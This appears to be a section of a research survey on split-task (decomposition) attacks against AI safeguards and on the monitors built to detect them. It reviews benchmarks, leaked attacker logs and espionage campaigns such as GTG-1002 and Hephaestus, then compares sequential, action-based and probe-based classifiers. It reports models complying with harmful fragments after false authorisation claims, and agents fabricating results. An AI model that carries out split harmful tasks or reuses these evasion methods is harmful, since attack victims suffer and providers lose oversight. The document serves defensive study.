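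Splitting a task also works only if the provider has reason to allow each piece. If only a thief would ask for a piece, the provider can block it without affecting legitimate users. A chatbot that sells train tickets can refuse every question about chemistry, because its customers don't need the answers. A provider could also approve a fixed list of questions and replies and check every combination in advance, but this soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 approved replies can form about 1.4 quadrillion different sets of six.

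General-purpose assistants can refuse far fewer requests. Smaller pieces look more innocent and have more legitimate uses, but they leave the user more work. A provider that blocks the large pieces and permits the small ones may still stop people who lack the skill to assemble them, which is a real benefit.

Finally, limiting the number of questions reduces total leakage. If the user can extract only one bit per reply, a page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each takes 24,000 questions, or 240 days at 100 questions a day. That delay would protect the answer to a treasure hunt that ends on Sunday, but not information that stays dangerous for years.

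However, ordinary replies contain much more than one bit. The attacking model in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* could ask at most six questions and still learned forbidden answers. A limit on questions low enough to stop it would also block ordinary uses, such as planning a holiday. A limit for each account does little against a user with several accounts.

A company also cannot count queries that it does not receive. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a decoder that extracts hidden context from a model's replies. Training it on one leaky model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, took roughly 2,000 to 4,000 queries and less than $8. Those queries go to the public version of the model, so a company that runs its own chatbot on that model never sees them. In the same test, the decoder did no better than chance on the resistant models, however many queries it was trained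 on, so small leaks add up only if each reply leaks something.

The impossibility argument also concerns filters that check each reply separately. A stateful detector would face the auditing problems that Dwork and Roth describe, but it could use the earlier questions as evidence.

### Why there is no agreed budget for text

There is no agreed leakage budget for open-ended text. A database designer needs to protect each person's record and can calculate how much one record could change an answer. A language model provider would need a complete list of forbidden answers, which nobody can write, and would need to know what users already know. For a user who lacks only the last piece of a plan, almost any limit that allows a useful reply is too generous. If the provider assumes that all users are beginners, it will underestimate leakage, as in the treasure hunt.

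Adding noise also works poorly for text. A headcount that is off by ten is still useful to a planner, but a recipe with a random wrong ingredient is bad for an honest cook. A determined attacker could ask again, compare the versions and correct the error.

Bits are also a poor measure of harm. The answer to "Is the prize in the left half of the room?" contains one bit, and a long history of the building contains thousands, but only the first helps a treasure hunter. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* avoids this problem by counting only information about the forbidden answer. The researchers could calculate that because they used multiple-choice questions, where a model can assign a probability to each option. People can write a working program or a persuasive letter in countless ways, so there is no comparable list of options for those tasks.

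*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) estimates leakage from free text and finds that the number of queries an adaptive attacker needs is roughly inversely proportional to that leakage. However, its estimates are lower bounds, and a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

Even for databases, experts have no standard value of $\varepsilon$. Murtagh and Vadhan give 0.1 as a typical example and Steinke gives about 1. These figures are at least comparable, because both refer to the same definition. But two AI companies that each promised to leak "at most one bit" could mean quite different things, depending on which answers they counted as forbidden and what they assumed their users already knew.

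## Evidence that split tasks get past AI safeguards

The argument about leakage rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often people get a split task past a filter. Researchers began testing this with benchmarks in 2024, and AI and security companies have since described real attacks in which attackers divided the work into steps.

### Whether the steps get through

A split task can succeed only if the safeguard accepts most of the steps. The three guard models in the DecompBench check rated 96.5% to 97.3% of the steps harmless. Tasks had six steps on average, and a guard model that flagged 3% of steps at random would flag nothing in $0.97^6$, or 83%, of six-step tasks. In the other 17%, it would flag at least one step, and the user could reword that step and try again.

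The researchers set out to produce steps that look harmless, so these percentages partly measure how well they succeeded. The percentages also don't show whether a flag on one of these steps is evidence of misuse, which it would not be if the same guard models flagged 3% of ordinary office instructions.

The tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight* are for agents that use tools such as databases, code repositories, messaging systems and cloud storage. The researchers listed 335 neutral actions that an agent could take with these tools, and wrote 101 task templates by hand. Each template sets out the stages of a harmful task and the dependencies between them. Software then filled in the templates with specific actions, and the researchers checked the results. Nearly half of the 253 finished tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

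GPT-4o, which split the tasks, received only the harmful task and a description of the computer system. This makes the test more realistic, since an attacker would not have the researchers' templates either.

Leading commercial agents usually refused the complete tasks but rarely refused the steps, and they often achieved the harmful goal. The researchers also attribute this success to small steps being easier to carry out. Honest users may get better results by splitting tasks too, so a higher success rate after splitting doesn't measure evasion alone.

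### One prompt, one conversation or separate sessions

An experiment from August 2026 came closer to measuring the effect of the boundaries between steps. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, took two harmful tasks, one in phishing and one involving an improvised incendiary weapon, and had an expert divide each into steps. They then gave the same steps to nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three ways:

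| How the steps arrived | What the model had in view | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| All in one prompt | Every step at once | 18.7% |
| Over several turns of one conversation | The current step and the earlier ones | 26% |
| In separate sessions | The current step and any output it needed | 37.4% |

The experiment consisted of 1,080 runs, 20 for each combination of model, task and delivery. The single prompt already contained the divided steps, so the comparison measures the effect of delivering them separately. It doesn't measure how much more often a split task succeeds than a direct request for the harmful result.

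Moving from one conversation to separate sessions added 11.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for moving from one prompt to several turns. The first increase is more worrying for a company whose monitor checks whole conversations but doesn't retain them afterwards.

Isak and Dressman report that the 95% confidence intervals for the three averages do not overlap. A standard calculation that treats the 360 runs in each row as independent gives slightly wider intervals, about 15–23%, 21–31% and 32–42%. The first two of these overlap, so the increase from one prompt to several turns is less certain than the increase from several turns to separate sessions. The runs also aren't really independent, because they all come from the same two tasks. More runs would make the averages for these tasks more precise but would provide almost no evidence about other tasks.

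A run counted as a success if the combined outputs earned at least half the points on a checklist, so some successes were incomplete. The researchers chose to give partial credit because an attacker who has most of a harmful tool is better off than one who has nothing. They acknowledge that the 50% threshold and the equal weight of each point are conventions, and that other choices would change the figures.

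Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise when the steps were spread out. Isak and Dressman suggest that these models balance capability and safety differently, but they did not test this explanation. Each model had only 40 runs per delivery method, so chance could easily hide or produce a ten-point rise. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models.

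Splitting also caused problems for the attacker. As the steps moved further apart, refusals made up a smaller share of the failed runs, and a larger share failed because an early step went wrong or a later agent lacked the context it needed. Even with separate sessions, almost 63% of runs failed.

In other ways the simulated attacker was fairly weak. It used one account, kept to one model family for each task, and did not change its approach after a refusal. Isak and Dressman expect that sending each step to the model least likely to refuse it would work better, which is one reason they want companies to monitor users over many sessions.

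They also summarise MOSAIC-Bench, a benchmark in which Jonathan Steinberg and Oren Gal tested AI coding agents. When someone spread a security flaw over a series of ordinary-looking work requests, the agents produced exploitable code 53–86% of the time. Language models that reviewed the code changes approved about a quarter of them. A software company is better placed to catch this than a chatbot provider, because all the pieces end up in its own code and a reviewer can examine them together, whereas in Isak and Dressman's experiment only the attacker had all the pieces.

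### Whether splitting gives attackers anything new

Bypassing a safeguard matters less if the attacker could have done the task without the safeguarded model. The early experiments therefore combined a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that doesn't.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) observes that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy, harmful one. For example, a student could ask the school chatbot that may not write essays for a detailed analysis of a novel. The chatbot would be doing the hard part of the essay without breaking its rule. The student could then have a much weaker model with no such rule turn the analysis into an essay.

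In their main test, the goal was to produce working code that contained a particular security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. These were the results for the strongest model they tested and three of the weak ones:

| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
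| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero by itself, whether the researchers asked for everything at once or in two steps. Splitting the task didn't help because the second step was openly harmful and the model refused it. The attack needed another model that would do the second step.

The paper's headline result, a jump from about 3% to 43%, exaggerates what a sensible attacker would gain from combining models. Someone with access to all these models could have used Mixtral alone and succeeded 25% of the time. In the best pair, adding a strong model that produced only secure code doubled that rate to 50%, which is still a large gain.

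Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether the code worked and contained the flaw, since paying security experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Claude generated the problems. Neither choice is likely to explain differences this large, although the exact percentages are less reliable. All the models are now obsolete, but it is still true that a company cannot establish how safe a model is by testing it alone, because its safety depends on which other models people can combine it with.

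That study did not check that its tasks were beyond the reach of every weak model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, designed a benchmark to do so. They define misuse uplift on a set of tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks an attacker completes with help from the strong model and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already do everything, uplift is zero however badly the strong model's safeguards fail.

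Older tests were poorly suited to measuring whether split tasks get past safeguards. On one, most weak models scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak. On another, two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing, so there were almost no refusals to get around.

Brown and colleagues called their method Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge to make them more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer, and from those kept the 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused. They then removed the questions that weak models could answer, which left 50 in biology. They also produced a set of cybersecurity questions.

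The attacker was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. In the table, "best jailbreak" is the highest score among four established jailbreak methods. The last column gives results for a version of the small model that the researchers trained to divide questions better.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split | Split after training |
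|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

GPT-5's results are the clearest evidence that split tasks are a concern. It refused nearly everything when asked directly and resisted jailbreaks fairly well, but splitting still got correct answers to half the questions. The Claude models' low scores in the first column are less informative because the researchers had selected questions that Claude models refused.

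The rise from 1% to 51% with GPT-5 overstates the gain. If each question has four options, guessing scores about 25%, and the weak model alone did about that well. By the researchers' definition, uplift is then roughly 25 percentage points. GPT-5's direct score is below chance only because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

GPT-5 also answered only 48% of the separate steps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%. Their safeguards stopped many steps, while the guard models in the DecompBench check accepted nearly all the steps in that test. The tests differ in several ways, so this doesn't prove that a model's own refusals work better than a separate guard. For example, a question close to dangerous biology may well look more suspicious than a routine database query.

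Attackers had little reason to split tasks when using the less guarded models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Both models answered most of the questions directly, and ordinary jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting. Splitting is therefore likely to matter more as companies get better at blocking direct requests and jailbreaks.

Training the small model to divide questions raised the score for six of the seven strong models, including a gain of almost 17 points for o3. The small model still lacked the biological knowledge to answer the questions itself. This supports the prediction that poor splitting, which now protects some systems, will protect them less in the future.

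With only 50 questions, a different selection could easily move any of these scores by ten points, although GPT-5's large gap between splitting and jailbreaks would probably remain. Brown and colleagues also relied on agreement among strong models, instead of expert checking, to decide which answers were correct. The benchmark shows that restricted knowledge gets past safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much closer that brings anyone to using it. Someone who picks the right option in a biology test would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to do harm.

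### What attackers' logs show

Evidence from real attackers became much richer in August 2026, when Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, described a collection of prompt logs, which AI coding tools save on the user's computer. Talos found the logs after attackers exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

Talos reports that attackers effectively bypassed safeguards by spreading risky work over several sessions and files. Axios adds that some of them started a new session partway through a task. A new session was the boundary that made the most difference in Isak and Dressman's experiment, so the laboratory result seems to match what attackers do in practice.

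But splitting was often unnecessary. Talos found no sophisticated technical tricks, and in many cases a user claimed to have permission and the model complied without checking. Talos lists false claims of ownership among the most common methods, but does not calculate how often these claims or splitting worked. The headline *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) gives splitting more prominence than the Talos study does.

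In one case, a longer memory would not have solved the whole problem. A man was using an AI system to run a huge bulk-email operation. The model recognised that the messages could mislead their recipients and explained why. After he made a single unverified claim about where the addresses came from, the model withdrew its objection and added an explanation that the files contradicted. The conversation already contained the evidence the model needed, so a safeguard that linked separate sessions would have helped only if it judged that evidence better.

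Models did sometimes refuse. One repeatedly objected to helping an operator build tools to overwhelm websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic tools. Another refused to attack an app, so the user moved to a model without safeguards, which did the work. In a separate campaign, the security company Trend Micro found that a false claim of authorisation did not always persuade the AI agent.

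The logs are a selected sample, which could bias the results in either direction. People who leave their logs exposed are presumably careless, so careful attackers who split tasks well may never appear in the sample. On the other hand, an attacker whose first request was firmly refused may have given up and left little to study. Talos also had no comparison group, so it couldn't tell whether a model that complied with a split task would have complied with the undivided request too.

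People also split up requests without trying to evade anyone. Brown and colleagues motivate their work with the case of the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several narrower questions but never asked directly how to build a bomb. He may have wanted to avoid a refusal, or he may have asked only about what he didn't know. The provider would have faced the same detection problem either way.

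### Attacks divided among many agents

The clearest example of deliberate splitting in the Talos study is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems. It resembles the software that red teams use to attack a client's systems, with permission, and find weaknesses. Hephaestus had more than a dozen AI agents with different roles and 15 written playbooks, each covering one stage of an operation. It could go from studying a target to establishing lasting access without human action.

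No agent had the full objective, so no single agent's work looked like a complete attack. Talos calls dividing the work this way the toolkit's core evasion technique. The operators ran several campaigns over a period of months and broke into multiple organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

The lack of objections may have other explanations. The operators also worded their instructions to avoid refusals, and Talos points out that attackers can run such tools on local models with no safeguards, which would comply with an undivided request too. Nobody has published a comparison in which one agent receives the whole plan.

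In November 2026, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. The number of agents does not show whether dividing the work got past a safeguard or only made it easier to organise. Engineers divide work among specialised agents in a similar way for ordinary reasons, such as keeping each agent's instructions short.

More is known about an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, because the company could examine how the attackers used its model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

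The attackers' software broke each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It tracked the operation's progress, collected the results from many sessions and decided what to request next. The treasure-hunt visitor can do the same work on paper, but the software did it faster than any person could.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account, it says people had to step in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it.

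This is good evidence that splitting helped, but the attackers also lied about who they were and why they wanted the work done. Anthropic considers that lie the key to getting Claude's cooperation. The two methods probably reinforced each other, because a false explanation is easier to believe when the model sees only a small, routine request instead of the whole operation.

The campaign also had failures that a benchmark score can hide. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

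Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained. At its peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Although splitting the task made each request less suspicious, the operation still required a great many requests. An attacker could work more slowly to avoid attention, but would lose much of the speed that made AI useful.

By September 2026 the approach had spread to every type of attacker Anthropic had investigated, from state agencies to individuals, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one espionage operation against about fifty organisations, a lead agent divided up the work and assigned the parts to many other agents at once. Anthropic stresses that it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so the cases show that such attacks happen but not how common they are.

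### How much skill an attacker needs

Splitting would be a smaller threat if only experts could divide an attack into useful steps. Talos concluded that an operator's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Novices could produce working tools but struggled to repair or improve them. In one operation, the AI assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords and never logged in. Skilled attackers built far more capable systems with similar help.

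*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found a weaker connection. The researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation.

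The studies measure different things, so both could be right. Talos examined the quality of what people built and whether it worked. The Anthropic score measures how concerned defenders should be, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Their study also included only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify in detail. This probably excluded many beginners who gave up early, which could make skill look less important than it is.

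The GTG-1002 attackers received the maximum risk score of 100, although they used no more attack techniques than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that linked the techniques together. Using a finished copy of that software takes much less skill than building it, and Anthropic's September report notes that anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of it. In November, Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warned that AI frameworks for security testing reduce the skill attackers need, which suggests that the limit Talos observed in August may not last.

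The same applies to dividing the task. Isak and Dressman relied on an expert to choose the steps, but the DecompBench researchers needed only GPT-4o and a prompt. Noticing when a model's plan is wrong still takes some knowledge.

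## Detecting a split task within one conversation or agent run

When someone sends every step of a split task in the same conversation, the provider has the whole task in its logs. A sequential monitor uses this record by scoring the conversation again each time a message arrives, while a filter that judges each message alone does not use it.

### How a sequential monitor works

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by what it reads, how often it scores and how it calculates the score. A threshold then decides which scores count as flags. A monitor for the treasure-hunt chatbot might work like this:

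1. The visitor asks which row the prize is in. The monitor, usually a separate language model, reads the question and rates it 3 out of 10 for suspicion.
2. The visitor asks when the cloakroom closes. The monitor reads both questions and again gives a 3.
3. The visitor asks which column the prize is in. The monitor reads all three questions and gives a 9.
4. The organisers have set the threshold at 8, so this is a flag, and the system withholds the reply.

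The column question might also have scored 3 on its own, but it scores 9 because the monitor's input still includes the row question.

With an agent, the monitor has to score each action before the agent carries it out. *StepGuard* (2026) therefore gives its guard model the user's request, the available tools, the earlier actions with their results, and the proposed next action.

Operators usually set the threshold by running the monitor on legitimate conversations. One high score is enough for a flag, so they look at the highest score in each conversation. An operator who can accept false alarms in 10% of conversations picks a threshold that only 10% of those highest scores reach. No such threshold exists if the monitor gives 15% of legitimate conversations the maximum possible score, because the operator must then either flag that entire 15% or never flag anything.

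A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more honest users. Anthropic blocks some harmless or low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Rereading the conversation also costs money. Suppose a conversation has 30 messages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) each. A filter that reads each message once processes 3,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads everything at every message processes 46,500. Running the monitor only after each of the agent's 15 messages cuts this to 24,000. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) avoids rereading by using a recurrent neural network that updates a compact record of the conversation at each turn. It adds less than 20 milliseconds of delay and reached an F1 of 0.84 on jailbreaks spread over several turns, compared with 0.67 for two open guard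 models. The record could presumably drop a detail that becomes important only later.

When a check blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the system by default passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If the user has turned this off, the conversation pauses and the user can edit the message. This helps an honest user who phrased something badly, but an attacker also learns which fragment to reword. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, partly to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

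Agents are harder to interrupt smoothly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action, but a task running through the API just stops. OpenAI warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs.

### DecomposedHarm

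*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks. These include agent tasks, image generation and question answering, and each has a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

The monitor reads the user's prompts so far, estimates the probability that their purpose is harmful, and halts the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues, who call the problem "surprisingly easy", tried ten models in this role. A small model with a carefully written prompt reached a defence success rate of 93%, better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and latency by 50%, probably compared with reasoning models.

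An attacker can try to hide the pattern by mixing in unrelated harmless requests. This padding made harmful tasks harder to recognise, but Chen and colleagues found that their monitors remained robust even against padding combined with an automated search for weaknesses. Pramod and colleagues repeated the test by inserting a harmless request into about half the gaps between steps, and recall fell by only one to five percentage points. The padding leaves every step in the monitor's input, so it would probably work better against a monitor that reads only the last few messages.

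The 93% needs some qualification because Chen and colleagues give full credit to any flag raised at or before the step that makes the harmful goal achievable, even one on the opening message.

The best prompt also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues got good results by giving small models worked examples or asking them to reason first. When Pramod and colleagues ran nine of these prompts on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, five had recall of 93–95% with false positives below 10%. The four that contained worked examples could not meet that limit because they gave 10–31% of legitimate conversations the maximum score. Asking for reasoning made the monitor's output 49 to 80 times as long and slightly raised its accuracy. On another open model, Qwen3.6, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly reduced accuracy.

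### Early, timely and late flags

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts to test when monitors flag misuse, as well as whether they do. DecomposedHarm supplied the split tasks, but only the user's side of them, usually about seven requests. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and invented the results of its tool calls. The transcripts are of four kinds:

| Transcripts | Number |
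|---|---:|
| Split tasks, half harmful and half harmless | 1,165 |
| Harmful split tasks with unrelated requests mixed in | 582 |
| Harmful split tasks that the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Prompt injections | 2,828 |

In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, and not from the user.

A flag receives credit only within the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the tool call that completes the goal. The median window is ten messages long for split tasks and two for prompt injections.

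Suppose the treasure-hunt help desk uses an agent that can open files and send text messages. The organisers have forbidden it to open their private prize list for visitors or tell anyone which locker wins.

| Message | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The visitor asks for a map of the lockers | Early |
| 2 | The agent fetches the public map | Early |
| 3 | The visitor asks which row the prize is in | Early |
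| 4 | The agent says it will check the private list | Timely |
| 5 | The agent opens the list and gives the row | Timely |
| 6 | The visitor asks it to text the full locker number to a friend | Timely |
| 7 | The agent says it will send the number | Timely |
| 8 | The agent calls the tool that sends the text | Timely |
| 9 | The agent reports that it has sent the text | Late |

A flag at message 1 would stop someone who has only asked for a map. At message 4 the agent is about to break a rule, and a flag can still keep it from opening the list. The friend has the locker number by message 9, so message 8 is the last chance to protect it, and a flag there works only if the monitor scores the tool call before it runs.

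The boundary can be harsh on early detection. A monitor that flags message 3, the request that led directly to the first forbidden action, gets no credit, while one that waits until message 4 gets full credit.

### Why accurate monitors flag at the wrong time

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were prompts for general language models and three were set-ups of guard models. Several had an AUC (also called AUROC) of about 0.95 on split tasks. But this measure ranks runs by their highest score, regardless of where in the run it occurs. A monitor that gives its highest score, 9, to message 1 of the treasure hunt has the same AUC as one that gives it to message 8.

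The next table shows where five of the monitors, running on Gemma 4, raised their first flag. Pramod and colleagues set each threshold in advance on a separate sample of legitimate conversations, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Early | In window | Late | Never |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent message, judging the action | 0.904 | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
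| Whole conversation, judging its overall purpose | 0.960 | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Quotations from the conversation, judging the agent | 0.953 | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| User messages and tool results, judging their purpose | 0.945 | 91% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

The monitor with the highest AUC put only 4% of its first flags in the window. The monitor in the fourth row did best. It uses one model call to pick out suspicious quotations and another to score them without the rest of the conversation.

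The paper's headline timing figures are higher, at 50% for the quotation monitor, 43% for the one that judges the latest action and 17% for the one that judges the overall purpose. To get these figures, the researchers chose the threshold that gave each monitor the best timing on the test data, which an operator could not do in advance.

The monitors' timing was poor almost entirely because they flagged too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparation that the labelling rules deliberately left out, such as drafting a misleading message without sending it. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was too late. Only one was on a run where nothing harmful had happened yet.

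Many other flags came one message early, like a flag on message 3 of the treasure hunt. When the researchers counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the second monitor's best result rose from 17% to 41%. Opening the window four messages sooner raised five monitors' results by 14 to 27 points.

Other researchers treat an early flag as an advantage. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measures how many turns before the harm a detector raises its flag. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a Markov model to estimate, from the current state of an agent's run, how likely the run is to reach a violation later. This caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it three steps at a time raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.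 The confidence intervals imply a test of only about 38 unsafe runs and 34 safe ones, but the gap in detection is too large to be chance.

Whether an early flag is a fault depends mostly on what it triggers. If it makes the system check the next tool call more closely, several steps of warning are useful. If it ends the run, the monitor will also stop people who do the same preparation for a good reason, like the steward who needs to know the prize's row. The harmless runs in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark are ordinary multi-step tasks, so a 10% false positive rate on them probably understates how often such people would be stopped.

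The researchers also tried a much lower limit on this rate, 2%, with their three main monitors on Gemma 4, for both split tasks and prompt injections. In five of the six combinations, no threshold could meet that limit.

The benchmark may also make detection look easier than it is. Gemma 4 had access to the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's messages, and it sometimes made the agent pursue that goal before the user had asked for it. This could help explain why a monitor that read one agent message at a time still caught 78% of harmful runs. When the researchers rewrote 50 runs without revealing the goal, one monitor's accuracy barely changed. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out other clues. The timing labels are also uncertain, because Claude Opus 5 chose where each window opens, and a model from another company picked the same message in only 27 of the 40 runs it labelled.

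### Judging the user's words or the agent's actions

Monitors that judge the words in a conversation do well on split tasks but fail on prompt injections. A monitor that judged the conversation's overall purpose had an AUC of 0.52 on injections, little better than guessing. When Pramod and colleagues asked it to judge the agent's latest action instead, its AUC on injections rose to 0.985, while its AUC on split tasks fell by less than 0.01.

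Suppose an agent is summarising a manager's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward her calendar to a stranger. Every injection transcript contains an instruction like this, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor can therefore distinguish the harmful transcripts by judging whether the agent forwards the calendar or finishes the summary, but not by judging the email's text, which is the same in both cases.

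The researchers found a similar problem with refusals. They copied harmful split tasks up to the first harmful commitment and had the agent refuse there. On Gemma 4, the monitor that judged overall purpose still flagged 95% of these runs. It rated the refusal itself 9.3 out of 10 on average, apparently because it treated a message explaining that a request looks like fraud as evidence of fraud. The monitor that judged the latest action gave the refusal the minimum score, but still flagged 47% of the runs because of earlier steps.

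Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent was about to prevent the harm. That is right for a monitor meant to block actions, but a company trying to find people who misuse its service would reasonably want to see the refused attempts too.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes the same difficulty with detectors that read a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. A detector with one fixed threshold can react to the user's request before the agent has done anything, and the same signal appears in runs that end in a refusal. Waiting for the run to finish would be worse, because the agent may have sent the email by then.

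Internal states can also reveal a gradual change. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures how far they have moved since the start of a conversation. If $h_0$ is the initial state, $h_t$ the state at turn $t$ and $u$ a direction associated with risk, the score is

$$(h_t - h_0)^\top u.$$

This method detected split tasks almost perfectly. It was unsuitable for openly malicious requests, which aren't built up from harmless parts, so a company would need another safeguard for those. A company that accesses someone else's model over the internet usually can't use the method, because it receives only the text.

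Judging actions is the better default for agents because it works on both kinds of attack and makes it harder to get past the monitor with an innocent explanation. Isak and Dressman argue that a user can easily disguise intent with harmless wording, and prefer to track what the outputs and tool calls make possible. Still, the user's words have the advantage of arriving before the agent has done anything. With a chatbot that only answers questions, the "action" is the reply, and the monitor may need the question to understand it.

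### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard that judges replies in this way. It is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its name comes from the constitution, a set of written rules that Anthropic uses to generate the classifiers' training examples.

Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. In the treasure hunt, if a visitor asks "Is the prize in row 3?" and the chatbot answers "Yes", an output classifier has only the word "Yes" to judge. An exchange classifier checks the question first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it. It uses the whole conversation so far as context, so it can detect that this "Yes" gives away the row.

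The exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but cost 50% more to run than the previous system. The researchers reduced the cost by adding a cheap first stage:

1. A linear probe checks every exchange. It calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal states, which the model has to compute anyway, so the extra cost is almost zero.
2. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not cause a flag.
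3. If the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier.
4. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier 0.45. If it is too high, the system refuses.

The system gives a doubtful exchange a second check instead of refusing it immediately, so the first stage, a probe, can tolerate many false alarms. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system scored real queries without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

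| System | Relative cost | Queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% extra computing for a model such as Claude Opus 4. The company also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the first version it published. The new design seems to account for only part of that drop, because the table shows that the older design refused just 0.073% in the later comparison.

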